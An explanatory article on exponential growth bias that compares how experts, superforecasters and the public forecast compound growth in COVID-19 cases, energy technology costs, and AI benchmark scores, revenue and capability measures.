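This is good evidence that professionals misread a type of graph common in their field, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate compound growth. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, exponential growth still curves upwards, and a straight line represents a power law. An ecologist could misread such a graph and still correctly work out how large a population will be after 25 years of growth at 5%. The survey also included no calculations, so it can't show how ecologists would perform with the software they normally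 use.

The student results are only a rough guide to how financial professionals would perform. A pension adviser may see hundreds of savings projections a year and come to remember what 40 years at 5% looks like. But an adviser who always reads the total off a screen may never need to estimate it. Teichman and Zamir note that people making long-term predictions rarely get the quick feedback on dozens of short-term predictions that could train their intuition.

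### Knowing when to calculate

Professionals may not need good intuition if they reliably notice when a problem calls for a calculation. Psychologists test something similar with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. One question is a version of the pond-weed riddle, in which a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked when the patch covers half the lake, people are tempted to say day 24, but the correct answer is day 47. This is easy to work out without a calculator once someone doubts the first answer that comes to mind.

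In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) found that people overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet. Cordes and colleagues point out that people who don't realise how error-prone their judgement is may not use optional help.

Training could make this worse if it raises confidence faster than accuracy. Before the explanation, the computer science students in Vilnius rated their confidence at 3.56 out of 5, against 3.02 for the language students, and found the tasks easier, but they had not done significantly better. An overconfident expert might skip a calculation that a less confident beginner would check.

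The usual experiments are badly suited to measuring the advantage experts get from knowing when they need a calculator. If researchers forbid calculators, experts can't use that knowledge. If researchers tell everyone to calculate, they give laypeople a reminder that experts might have given themselves. A better test would provide a calculator without telling participants to use it, then record who uses it and whether they enter the right calculation.

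At work, experts often use a computer model to do the compounding. Teichman and Zamir want governments to rely more on such models, because politicians who judge an epidemic by intuition are laypeople in this respect. Their proposal makes sense even if experts' intuition is no better than anyone else's, but it depends on someone choosing a sensible growth rate for the model.

None of these experiments measured how well experts choose that rate in their own field. The Vilnius prediction task came closest, since students had to decide which country's outbreak the Czech one resembled. But the data were invented, and the students had no special knowledge of epidemics. None of the experiments compared trained forecasters with other people either, so they don't show whether superforecasters share the bias.

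Researchers could examine all three advantages with one economic problem. They could ask forecasters, economists and laypeople to estimate quickly how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year, then offer a calculator and see who wants to revise the answer. They could then name a real country and ask each person what growth rate to expect there. Researchers could score the first two answers against a known correct value, but would have to wait for the country's actual growth to score the third.

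## Expert and crowd forecasts of the pandemic

Forecasting a real epidemic requires not only compounding but also judging how fast the virus is spreading, how many infections go unreported and when something will slow it down. Domain experts should know more than laypeople about all of these. In 2020 they forecast better than laypeople, but their early forecasts of cases and deaths were still mostly too low.

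### Guesses about the end of 2020

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compares four forecasts made in April 2020 by 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modellers, and only 19 were epidemiologists. For each forecast, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The table shows the median forecasts and, in brackets, the share of participants whose range contained the outcome.

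| Forecast for 31 December 2020 | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) | 11.8 |

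The median forecast among the most numerate quarter of laypeople was 25,000 deaths, which a University of Cambridge press release wrongly gave as the median for the public as a whole. Experts forecast deaths modestly better than this numerate group. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 3.3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.07).

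The other questions help to explain the low forecasts of deaths. Four million infections at 9.5 deaths per thousand would mean 38,000 deaths, fairly close to the experts' median of 30,000. Their estimate of the British fatality rate was nearly right, so they mainly expected too few infections. (The outcome for infections is itself an estimate, which the researchers obtained by dividing deaths by a fatality rate.)

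The public expected far too few infections but thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was. Both errors could come from mistaking confirmed cases for all infections, which is unrelated to compounding. Dividing deaths by too small a number of infections makes a virus look deadlier than it is.

A forecast from April to December is a poor test of exponential growth bias because growth was bound to slow long before the end of the year. The answers depended on when people thought growth would stop and whether they thought it would start again, as it did in a second wave that peaked in January 2021.

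Forecasts from March, when cases were still climbing steeply, are more informative. In a mid-March survey mentioned by Recchia and colleagues, members of the public in Germany estimated how many Germans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The death toll passed their median estimate 16 days later. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British health workers also underestimated the pandemic that month, though by less than other people did.

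### Weekly forecasts by disease modellers

A panel of American researchers made forecasts over much shorter periods. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020. Forty-one infectious-disease modellers took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the probabilities that the modellers gave to each outcome.

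At the start of each week, the panel forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, the combined forecasts were 51% too low on average. In the next nine, the average error was 2.5%.

Neglecting compounding could produce an error as large as the early error. At 40% a day, roughly the American growth rate in the third week of March, cases multiply by 7.5 in six days. Someone who extrapolates linearly expects them to multiply by only 3.4, which is 55% too low. But someone who expected growth of 23% a day and compounded it correctly would make the same forecast. The surveys didn't include a question about the growth rate, so their results can't distinguish neglect of compounding from an underestimate of the rate.

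Confirmed cases were also a poor measure of the epidemic's growth. When laboratories can suddenly process more tests, confirmed cases rise faster than infections. The modellers knew that most infections went undetected, and their median estimates of the share detected were between 6% and 16%. Some later models suggest the share may have been as low as 0.1%.

The improvement after the fourth survey doesn't show that the panel had learned to account for compound growth. McAndrew and Reich began sending the modellers feedback on 9 March, which may have helped, but the growth of cases also slowed during the spring. When cases grow 3% a day, a forecast that assumes linear growth is only about 1% too low after six days. High and low errors can also cancel out in an average. The fifth survey is in the accurate group, but Recchia and colleagues report that the upper limit of its 80% range for 22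 March was 24,180 cases, when the true number was 33,404.

The panel was also asked five times to forecast American COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Its central forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, all below the actual total of 336,802. But they don't resemble the forecasts of people who can't imagine rapid growth. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at 46%. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

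The modellers may have reached these numbers without compounding a growth rate. Forecasters can predict the size of an epidemic by estimating what share of the population will catch the virus and what share of those people will die. An expert who knows this method can avoid the bias in a long-range forecast and still misjudge next week's cases.

Trained forecasters had a mixed record. On 20 February, a group of superforecasters, people chosen because they were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, put the chance of more than 200,000 reported cases worldwide a month later at 3%. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, they saw no reason to change this two weeks later. The total reached 200,000 on 19 March. Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counts the group's forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 cases by 20 March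 as a success, because the total left that range only a day early. Both descriptions are fair, but the 3% is more revealing because it shows that the group was far too sure the total would stay inside the range.

Worldwide totals can mislead even a careful forecaster, because they combine outbreaks at different stages. Suppose one outbreak has stopped at 75,000 cases and another has 1,000 cases that double every four days. The combined total rises by little more than 1% in the first four days, but it passes 200,000 within four weeks. A forecaster who assumed the small outbreak would keep adding 1,000 cases every four days would expect a total of only 83,000, and one who looked only at the combined total might expect even fewer. Either mistake could have produced the superforecasters' 3% estimate, and we can't tell which from a single missed forecast.

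Neither trained forecasters nor domain experts have been consistently more accurate in comparisons between the two. In early May, McAndrew and Reich's modellers gave a median forecast of 256,000 American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, which was closer to the actual number than the median of 197,000 among users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Recchia and colleagues note that Metaculus users seem to have beaten experts in infectious-disease modelling on several other questions about the pandemic.

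### Crowds against epidemiological models

Epidemiological models calculate compound growth, so comparing their forecasts with people's might reveal errors in people's intuition. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021. Of the 32 participants, 17 described themselves as experts in forecasting, statistics or epidemiology. Most participants dropped out after one round, and the median number of forecasters per question was six.

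The participants forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues compared the participants' combined forecast with an ensemble, which combined about five models from other research teams. They scored the forecasts with a measure that penalises wide ranges and outcomes outside the predicted range, so a lower score is better.

In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people can foresee changes that are hard to model, but have trouble judging how today's cases will turn into later deaths. The crowd was also overconfident. Its 90% ranges contained only 55% of case numbers two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

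The crowd and the ensemble both forecast too few German cases in October, when cases were rising quickly, and far too many after cases peaked in November. One of Bosse and colleagues' own models made the largest errors after the peak. It assumed that each infected person would go on infecting the same number of others, so it continued the latest exponential trend without limit. Its score for cases was 40% higher (worse) than the ensemble's. The model compounded growth correctly, but this led to large errors because the growth rate was about to change.

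The crowd forecasters adapted to the fall in cases faster than the models did, perhaps because they knew that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November. Forecasts that look too low next to an extrapolated curve may therefore reflect sensible expectations about government policy.

### A simulation that does the compounding

In 2021 the same team tested a way to combine people's knowledge of events with a computer's ability to calculate compound growth. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes the public tournament they ran for 13 weeks between May and August. Ninety people took part, including 21 self-described experts, but most again made only one submission.

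Participants could use two online forms. On the first, they directly forecast weekly cases and deaths. On the second, they forecast the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The form showed a computer's estimate of R, which participants could adjust for each of the next four weeks and the two weeks just past. A simulation then calculated new infections from this rule:

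new infections today = R × weighted average of new infections on earlier days

The weights reflect how long people usually take to pass on the virus. If everyone did so after exactly five days and R were 1.5, 1,000 new infections would lead to 1,500, then 2,250, 3,375 and, after 20 days, about 5,060. Someone who assumed linear growth would expect 3,000, but on this form they would only have to enter the value of R. The simulation also allowed for the delay between infection and a reported test result, and participants could see the resulting case numbers before they submitted a forecast.

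A second calculation forecast deaths by multiplying cases by a fixed fatality ratio and adding a further delay. Participants could not see the result or change the ratio.

The table shows the scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, scaled so that an ensemble of models scores 1. The team calculated every score twice, once with the original numbers and once with their logarithms.

| Target and scale | Direct forecasts | Forecasts through R | Both combined |
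|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Cases, logarithmic scale | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Deaths, ordinary scale | 0.89 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| Deaths, logarithmic scale | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

The simulation did not clearly beat direct forecasts. It predicted cases worse on the ordinary scale and slightly better on the logarithmic one, and it predicted deaths about twice as badly on both. The deaths result is weak evidence about compounding, because the simulation held the fatality ratio fixed while vaccination and changes in the age of infected people were altering it.

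The choice of scale reversed the ranking for cases because it changes the penalty for overestimates. If the true number is 100,000, a forecast of 200,000 is wrong by 100,000 and a forecast of 50,000 is wrong by 50,000. On a logarithmic scale, both are wrong by 0.69. British cases peaked on 17 July 2021, and forecasts through R were especially high around that date. On the ordinary scale, those few weeks dominated the average score. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to June and early July, when the models' forecasts had been further below the true numbers than the crowd's.

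The logarithmic scale suits research on exponential growth bias better because, as Bosse and colleagues explain in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, it measures the error in the forecast growth rate. A forecast of half the true number two weeks ahead is off by 0.69 over 14 days, so the forecaster underestimated growth by about 5 percentage points a day. A hospital manager who has to find beds may still care more about the error in the number of patients.

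The differences in the table are small for cases, and a median of only six people a week used the R form. When Bosse and colleagues compared forecasts the same person made on both forms, the results for cases were similar. Better forecasters tended to improve with the R form, while weaker ones did worse. The form may help only people who already understand R, but the sample was too small to be sure.

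Expertise made little difference to forecast scores. For cases two weeks ahead, the experts' combined score was better than the non-experts' by about 5% on the logarithmic scale and 1% on the ordinary one. For deaths, the experts were worse on the logarithmic scale but better on the ordinary one. The experts' ranges for cases were more realistic, however, with their 90% ranges containing the outcome 77% of the time, compared with 54% for non-experts.

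Human forecasters did worse than the models at predicting COVID-19 deaths in Germany and Poland, but not clearly in Britain. Their direct British forecasts scored 11% better than the models on the ordinary scale and about the same on the logarithmic one. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* states that the human forecasters did worse on deaths in both of the team's COVID-19 studies, which is right for Germany and Poland but not for these British forecasts.

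### Growth, peaks and the cause of the misses

Exponential growth bias should make forecasts too low while cases are growing, but it can't explain why a forecaster expects growth to continue after it has stopped. The British forecasts made on 19 July 2021, two days after the peak, were far too high for the end of the month because the forecasters had overestimated the growth rate.

In Germany and Britain, forecasts were too low as cases rose, too high after the peak and too low when cases started to rise again. Slow recognition of changes in trend would produce this whole pattern. Someone who calculates compound growth correctly but uses last month's growth rate will forecast too few cases when growth speeds up and too many when it stops. Exponential growth bias may have made the low forecasts lower, but it isn't needed to explain them.

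Anchoring could have had the same effect. In both studies, the default forecast on the direct form repeated the latest weekly number. Participants who adjusted it too little would forecast too low during growth and too high during a decline. On the R form, the default was the current estimate of R, which implied continued growth whenever R was above 1. Forecasts made through R tended to be higher than direct ones. This could be because the simulation corrected a tendency to neglect compounding, or because people left each default almost unchanged.

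Computer models, which don't rely on intuition about compounding, also missed upswings. The German model that continued exponential trends still forecast too few cases when growth resumed in December. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that models generally did worse when cases were rising, and worst early in the Omicron wave at the end of 2021, when the number of reported cases fell outside the forecasts' 95% range in most places. Some of the human errors during growth must therefore reflect how hard it is to foresee a new wave.

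Forecasters may also give low numbers because they expect a lockdown. A lockdown has less effect on reported cases over the first week or two, since people who catch the virus today take several days to develop symptoms and get a test result. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead partly for this reason. The American panel's early forecasts, which were half the true number within a week, are therefore better evidence of the bias than any forecast for the end of the year. Expanding testing and a low estimate of the growth rate are still plausible explanations for the low forecasts, though.

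Over longer periods, researchers can ask for a separate forecast under each policy. McAndrew and Reich's panel forecast daily cases this way for three states, three to five weeks ahead. For Texas, it forecast 1,358 cases a day if the state continued to loosen restrictions and 825 if it didn't. Texas reopened shops, and the first forecast was 23% too low. The forecasts for the policies closest to what happened were 18% too low in Georgia and 5% too high in Washington state. These errors are modest, but three forecasts are too few to show a general tendency. The researchers also had to judge which policy each state had followed. Washington, for example, reopened 25 of its 39 counties.

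Expectations about later waves are harder to rule out as a cause of low forecasts. In April 2020, the Pulitzer Center reported that McAndrew and Reich's modellers expected monthly American deaths to peak no later than that month. Anyone who believed this would forecast a low total for the year, even if they calculated exponential growth correctly.

Experts have also made large errors in the opposite direction. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2014 Ebola outbreak killed fewer people than experts had predicted. Only 37% of published forecasts, including those from models, came within 50% of the true number of deaths. Even among seven best-case forecasts, four were too high.

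## Expert forecasts of technology

A new product often spreads like an epidemic, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the people who want it have it. Experts who forecast technology also have to predict how fast it will become cheaper and better. They have often expected too little progress, and exponential growth bias is a plausible cause. The bias explains low forecasts of adoption better than high forecasts of cost, because someone who assumes a cost will fall in a straight line will expect it to fall too far.

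### How a technology spreads

Suppose 1% of households own an electric car and that share doubles every two years. After ten years it has doubled five times and reached 32%. Someone who sees the share rise by one percentage point in the first two years, and assumes it will keep rising by half a point a year, expects only 6%.

The share can't keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it to 128%. Forecasters therefore often use an S-curve, which flattens as the market fills up. A simple version doubles the odds of ownership (the number of owners for each non-owner) instead of the share. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 32 to 99 after five doublings, so about 24% of households (32 of every 131) own an electric car.

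| Years | Share doubles | Odds double (S-curve) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 6 | 8% | 7.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 32% | 24% | 6% |
| 14 | 128% | 56% | 8% |
| 20 | 1,024% | 91% | 11% |

Assuming linear growth therefore causes a large error even in a market that eventually saturates. But it is also very hard to tell from early sales where growth will stop. If only 30% of households will ever want an electric car, an S-curve with that ceiling reaches 1.9% after two years, compared with 2.0% in the table, and 16% after ten years, compared with 24%. A forecaster who predicts 16% may have calculated correctly but assumed too low a ceiling.

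### Official forecasts of solar power

In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The agency had projected growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by around 40% a year up to 2016.

The 2030 figure alone doesn't show whether the forecasters neglected compounding or estimated too low a growth rate. A straight line that adds 10 or 11 gigawatts of new panels a year reaches the same total as 12% annual growth, correctly compounded. Official forecasters also normally leave the compounding to a computer model.

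*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that such projections often describe the best pathway an energy model can find under particular assumptions about costs and policy, rather than a best guess about what will happen. If governments subsidise solar panels more than the model assumed, capacity will exceed the projection even if nobody misjudged exponential growth. Small technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps are also especially hard to project, because their spread depends on non-technical conditions that differ from country to country.

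Pessimistic cost assumptions can have the same effect. A model in which solar panels stay expensive will project few installations, even if it calculates compound growth correctly. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 collection of cost data for energy modellers, says that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Some of the error in forecasts of solar capacity may therefore come from wrong assumptions about price.

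Exponential growth bias could make households either more or less likely to buy solar panels. If a yearly electricity bill of $1,000 rises by 4% a year, it will be about $2,670 after 25 years, but someone who assumes it rises by the same dollar amount each year expects $2,000 and so undervalues the panels. The same person would also underestimate what the purchase money could have earned in a savings account, which makes the panels look like a better deal. Official solar forecasts can't show which effect is stronger, and the research linking the bias to saving, debt and pandemic precautions didn't measure whether people adopted new technologies.

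### Cost forecasts for six energy technologies

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for asking experts for estimates and how uncertain those estimates are. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' estimates with the forecasts of simple trend models for six energy technologies, chosen because they had both experts' estimates and real costs for them. They made forecasts as of various past years and checked them against costs in 2019.

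The models used one of two rules. Under Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied the cost of building aircraft, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the cost is now C and the total made so far is X₀, the cost when the total reaches X is

C × (X / X₀)^(−w)

With w at 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. Moore's law originally described the number of components on a computer chip. Applied to costs, it assumes a fall of a constant percentage d per year, so that after t years the cost is

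C × (1 − d)^t

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant rate. If total production doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% a year. The forecasts differ when the growth rate changes. If total production starts doubling only every two years, Wright's law predicts the cost will fall by about 11% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 20%.

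The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to those costs. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The models compound automatically, so neglect of compounding can't be the only reason the forecasts were too pessimistic. Progress must often have been faster than the earlier trend.

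Meng and colleagues also produced forecasts for 2030, in which the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models' cost forecasts were lower than the experts' for the more modular technologies, which are built from many small, similar units, as solar panels are. These disagreements matter for policy. Way et al. (2022) estimate that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage, and they want energy models to allow for a high probability of cheap renewables.

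The comparison covers a particular period and technologies whose costs are correlated. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, acknowledged this important limit in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research centre in Italy. If cheaper manufacturing or generous subsidies lowered several costs at once, the experts made one mistake that shows up several times, and the six technologies are much weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be.

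### What the bias predicts for a falling cost

Suppose a technology costs 100 and its cost falls by 20% a year. After five years it costs 33. Someone who treats the decline as fully linear subtracts 20 every year and expects the technology to be free by then. This form of the bias makes forecasters too optimistic about progress, whereas Meng and colleagues found forecasters who were too pessimistic.

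A shrunken exponent, another form of the bias, fits better. At 0.5 it gives a cost of 57, an error in the same direction as most of the Utrecht students' errors with falling series. Levy and Tasoff's partial compounding, in contrast, gives 9 when α is 0.5.

A forecaster could also extrapolate linearly from the amount that a dollar buys, instead of from the cost. When a cost falls by 20% a year, that amount rises by 25% a year. Someone who adds 25% of the starting amount each year expects a dollar to buy 2.25 times as much after five years, but it will buy about three times as much. Their forecast implies that the cost will be 44% of its starting level, which is too high.

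The bias can also enter through the forecast of production. Suppose the cost falls because total production doubles every year, as in the example of Wright's law. After five years, production will have multiplied by 32. A forecaster who expects production to grow each year by the same amount as in the first year will predict that it multiplies by only 6, which is about two and a half doublings instead of five. If the forecaster then applies Wright's law correctly, the predicted cost is 56.

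| How the forecaster reasons | Cost expected after five years |
|---|---|
| Compounds the 20% fall correctly | 33 |
| Linearises the cost | 0 |
| Compounds partially (α = 0.5) | 9 |
| Linearises what a dollar buys | 44 |
| Linearises production, then applies Wright's law | 56 |
| Uses a shrunken exponent (β = 0.5) | 57 |
| Expects production to double every two years, then applies Wright's law | 57 |
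| Expects the cost to level off at 40 | 60 |

The last two forecasters handle exponential growth correctly. One expects slower sales, and the other expects the part of the cost above 40 to fall by 20% a year. Yet their answers are almost the same as those of the forecasters who linearise production or shrink the exponent, so a forecast of about 57 is no evidence of the bias unless we also know how the expert reached it. Researchers could find out by asking experts for expected production and the expected saving from each doubling, as well as the final cost.

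Exponential growth bias matters little for technologies whose costs fall slowly. A cost that falls by 5% a year goes from 100 to 77 in five years, while a linear projection gives 75. The possible error is larger when costs fall faster, so solar panels and batteries are much better places to look for the bias than technologies whose costs hardly change.

### Caution, reputation and expected limits

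Experts may also give forecasts that are more conservative than their beliefs. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir, interviewed in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, says they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will drop by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has done so. That requires a drop of only about 15% a year. An expert might expect the 15%, compound it correctly and still publicly forecast a smaller total drop.

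If reputation is the main problem, experts should make bolder forecasts in private, or when they are rewarded for accuracy. Meng and colleagues' comparison of forecasts with costs can't test this. Reputation also can't explain why the trend models were too pessimistic, since their forecasts come from a formula, though the people who choose the formula do have reputations to lose.

Expecting costs to reach a limit is a more defensible reason for cautious forecasts. Gambhir thinks falling prices could reach a floor, and solar prices did rise slightly in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became very expensive. Every product needs some materials and labour, so no cost can fall at a constant percentage forever. An expert who allowed for a floor in 2010 would have been wrong about the following decade without having reasoned badly. Technology may also spread more slowly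 than its price suggests. Quartz reported that the adoption of renewable energy lagged because of politics and opposition from established energy companies, even while costs fell below experts' forecasts.

Experts may understand a technology well but still predict its future cost poorly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts instead rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each has to be customised. Sievert and colleagues used data from other technologies to convert these ratings into an expected cost reduction for each doubling of production. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

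That is encouraging, but testing a method on past costs is easier than forecasting future ones. Anyone who rates a solar panel today already knows that it became cheap, and a range can overlap with the true value just because it is wide. The result is equally consistent with exponential growth bias, since the method doesn't require experts to extrapolate, and with caution, since they can call a component simple without having to defend a startling price.

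### A tournament for superforecasters and domain experts

If caution or exponential growth bias affected every forecast of technology, experts would underestimate progress in every technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were split roughly equally between superforecasters and domain experts. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the questions.

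Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that occurred. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth result was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025.

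| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

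Extrapolating a falling cost in a straight line produces forecasts that are too low, but it can't explain an error this large in the price of hydrogen. A cost that falls by 20% a year goes from 100 to 64 in two years, while a straight line gives 60. The forecasts of carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high, whereas exponential growth bias predicts that forecasts of a growing quantity will be too low. The forecasters in this tournament could evidently imagine very rapid growth, at least for a technology they expected people to build.

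The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all six cases, so their errors were smaller on AI but larger on the climate technologies. A general tendency to expect more change would explain this pattern, even if neither group was better at judging exponential growth. The two groups had nearly identical accuracy over all 38 questions, but these included subjects such as nuclear weapons and bioweapons, and averaging over them obscures the superforecasters' larger errors on AI. The overall result therefore doesn't show that the groups handle exponential growth equally well.

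Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than a forecast of no change or an extension of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the extended trend. The comparison between the energy experts and Moore's law gave a similar result.

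### Scores that stop at 100%

The AI benchmarks are a poor test of whether forecasters foresee exponential growth, although the results look like a striking failure to do so. No model can answer more than 100% of the questions correctly, so a score of 60% can't double. Scores often follow an S-curve instead, and a linear forecast can be too low or too high depending on where on the curve it starts.

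Forecasts that assume a benchmark score will rise by the same number of points each year can be too low early in the benchmark's life and too high later. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly and the odds of a correct answer double every year. The score rises to 18% after one year and 78% after five, but adding eight points a year gives only about 50% after five. By the third year the score is 47%, and it rises 17 points in the next year. Adding 17 points a year from the third year gives 98% in the sixth, when the correct value is 88%.

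An Olympiad medal or a famous proof is an even less suitable test because it either happens or doesn't, and nobody can work out the correct date by compounding a growth rate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 report discussed below, records that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, and OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. The early date doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong.

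Unlike benchmark scores, company revenue has no ceiling. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, forecast both for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks. They were 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, 12 to 13 points too low for a test of computer use, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Their error on revenue was much larger. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

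The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew about 4.8-fold in a year, or 14% a month. Someone who started from the true figure and added 14% of that amount each month would have expected about $17 billion, close to the median forecast. Linearising could therefore produce an error of about this size.

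The respondents' explanations suggest a different cause. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. A yearly multiple doesn't compound in a one-year forecast, so these people chose too low a growth rate. Even tripling the updated figure gives only $19.2 billion. This is among the best evidence on why a technology forecast missed, because it includes some of the forecasters' reasoning. However, only 33 people explained their answers, and many of the explanations were vague. The respondents were also unusually confident about AI, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

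### Forecasts of AI by the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the first comparisons with real progress, many forecasts were again too low.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The leading models had each solved only one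 before, but together they had solved three.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, publishes a measure with no maximum, called the time horizon. It is the time a human expert would need to complete the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes forecasts of this measure from April and May 2026. The best model then had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

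The experts' forecasts for later years give a rough check on whether they linearised. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. If it instead grew by the same number of hours each month, it would get there in autumn 2028. The median expert said 2030, later than either date, so these experts must have expected progress to slow down or given inconsistent answers to the two questions. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is consistent with linearising. But a superforecaster who expected a mild slowdown would also say 2028, and the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

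One panellist, Todd (2026), recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in August 2025 he forecast AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been unsure whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

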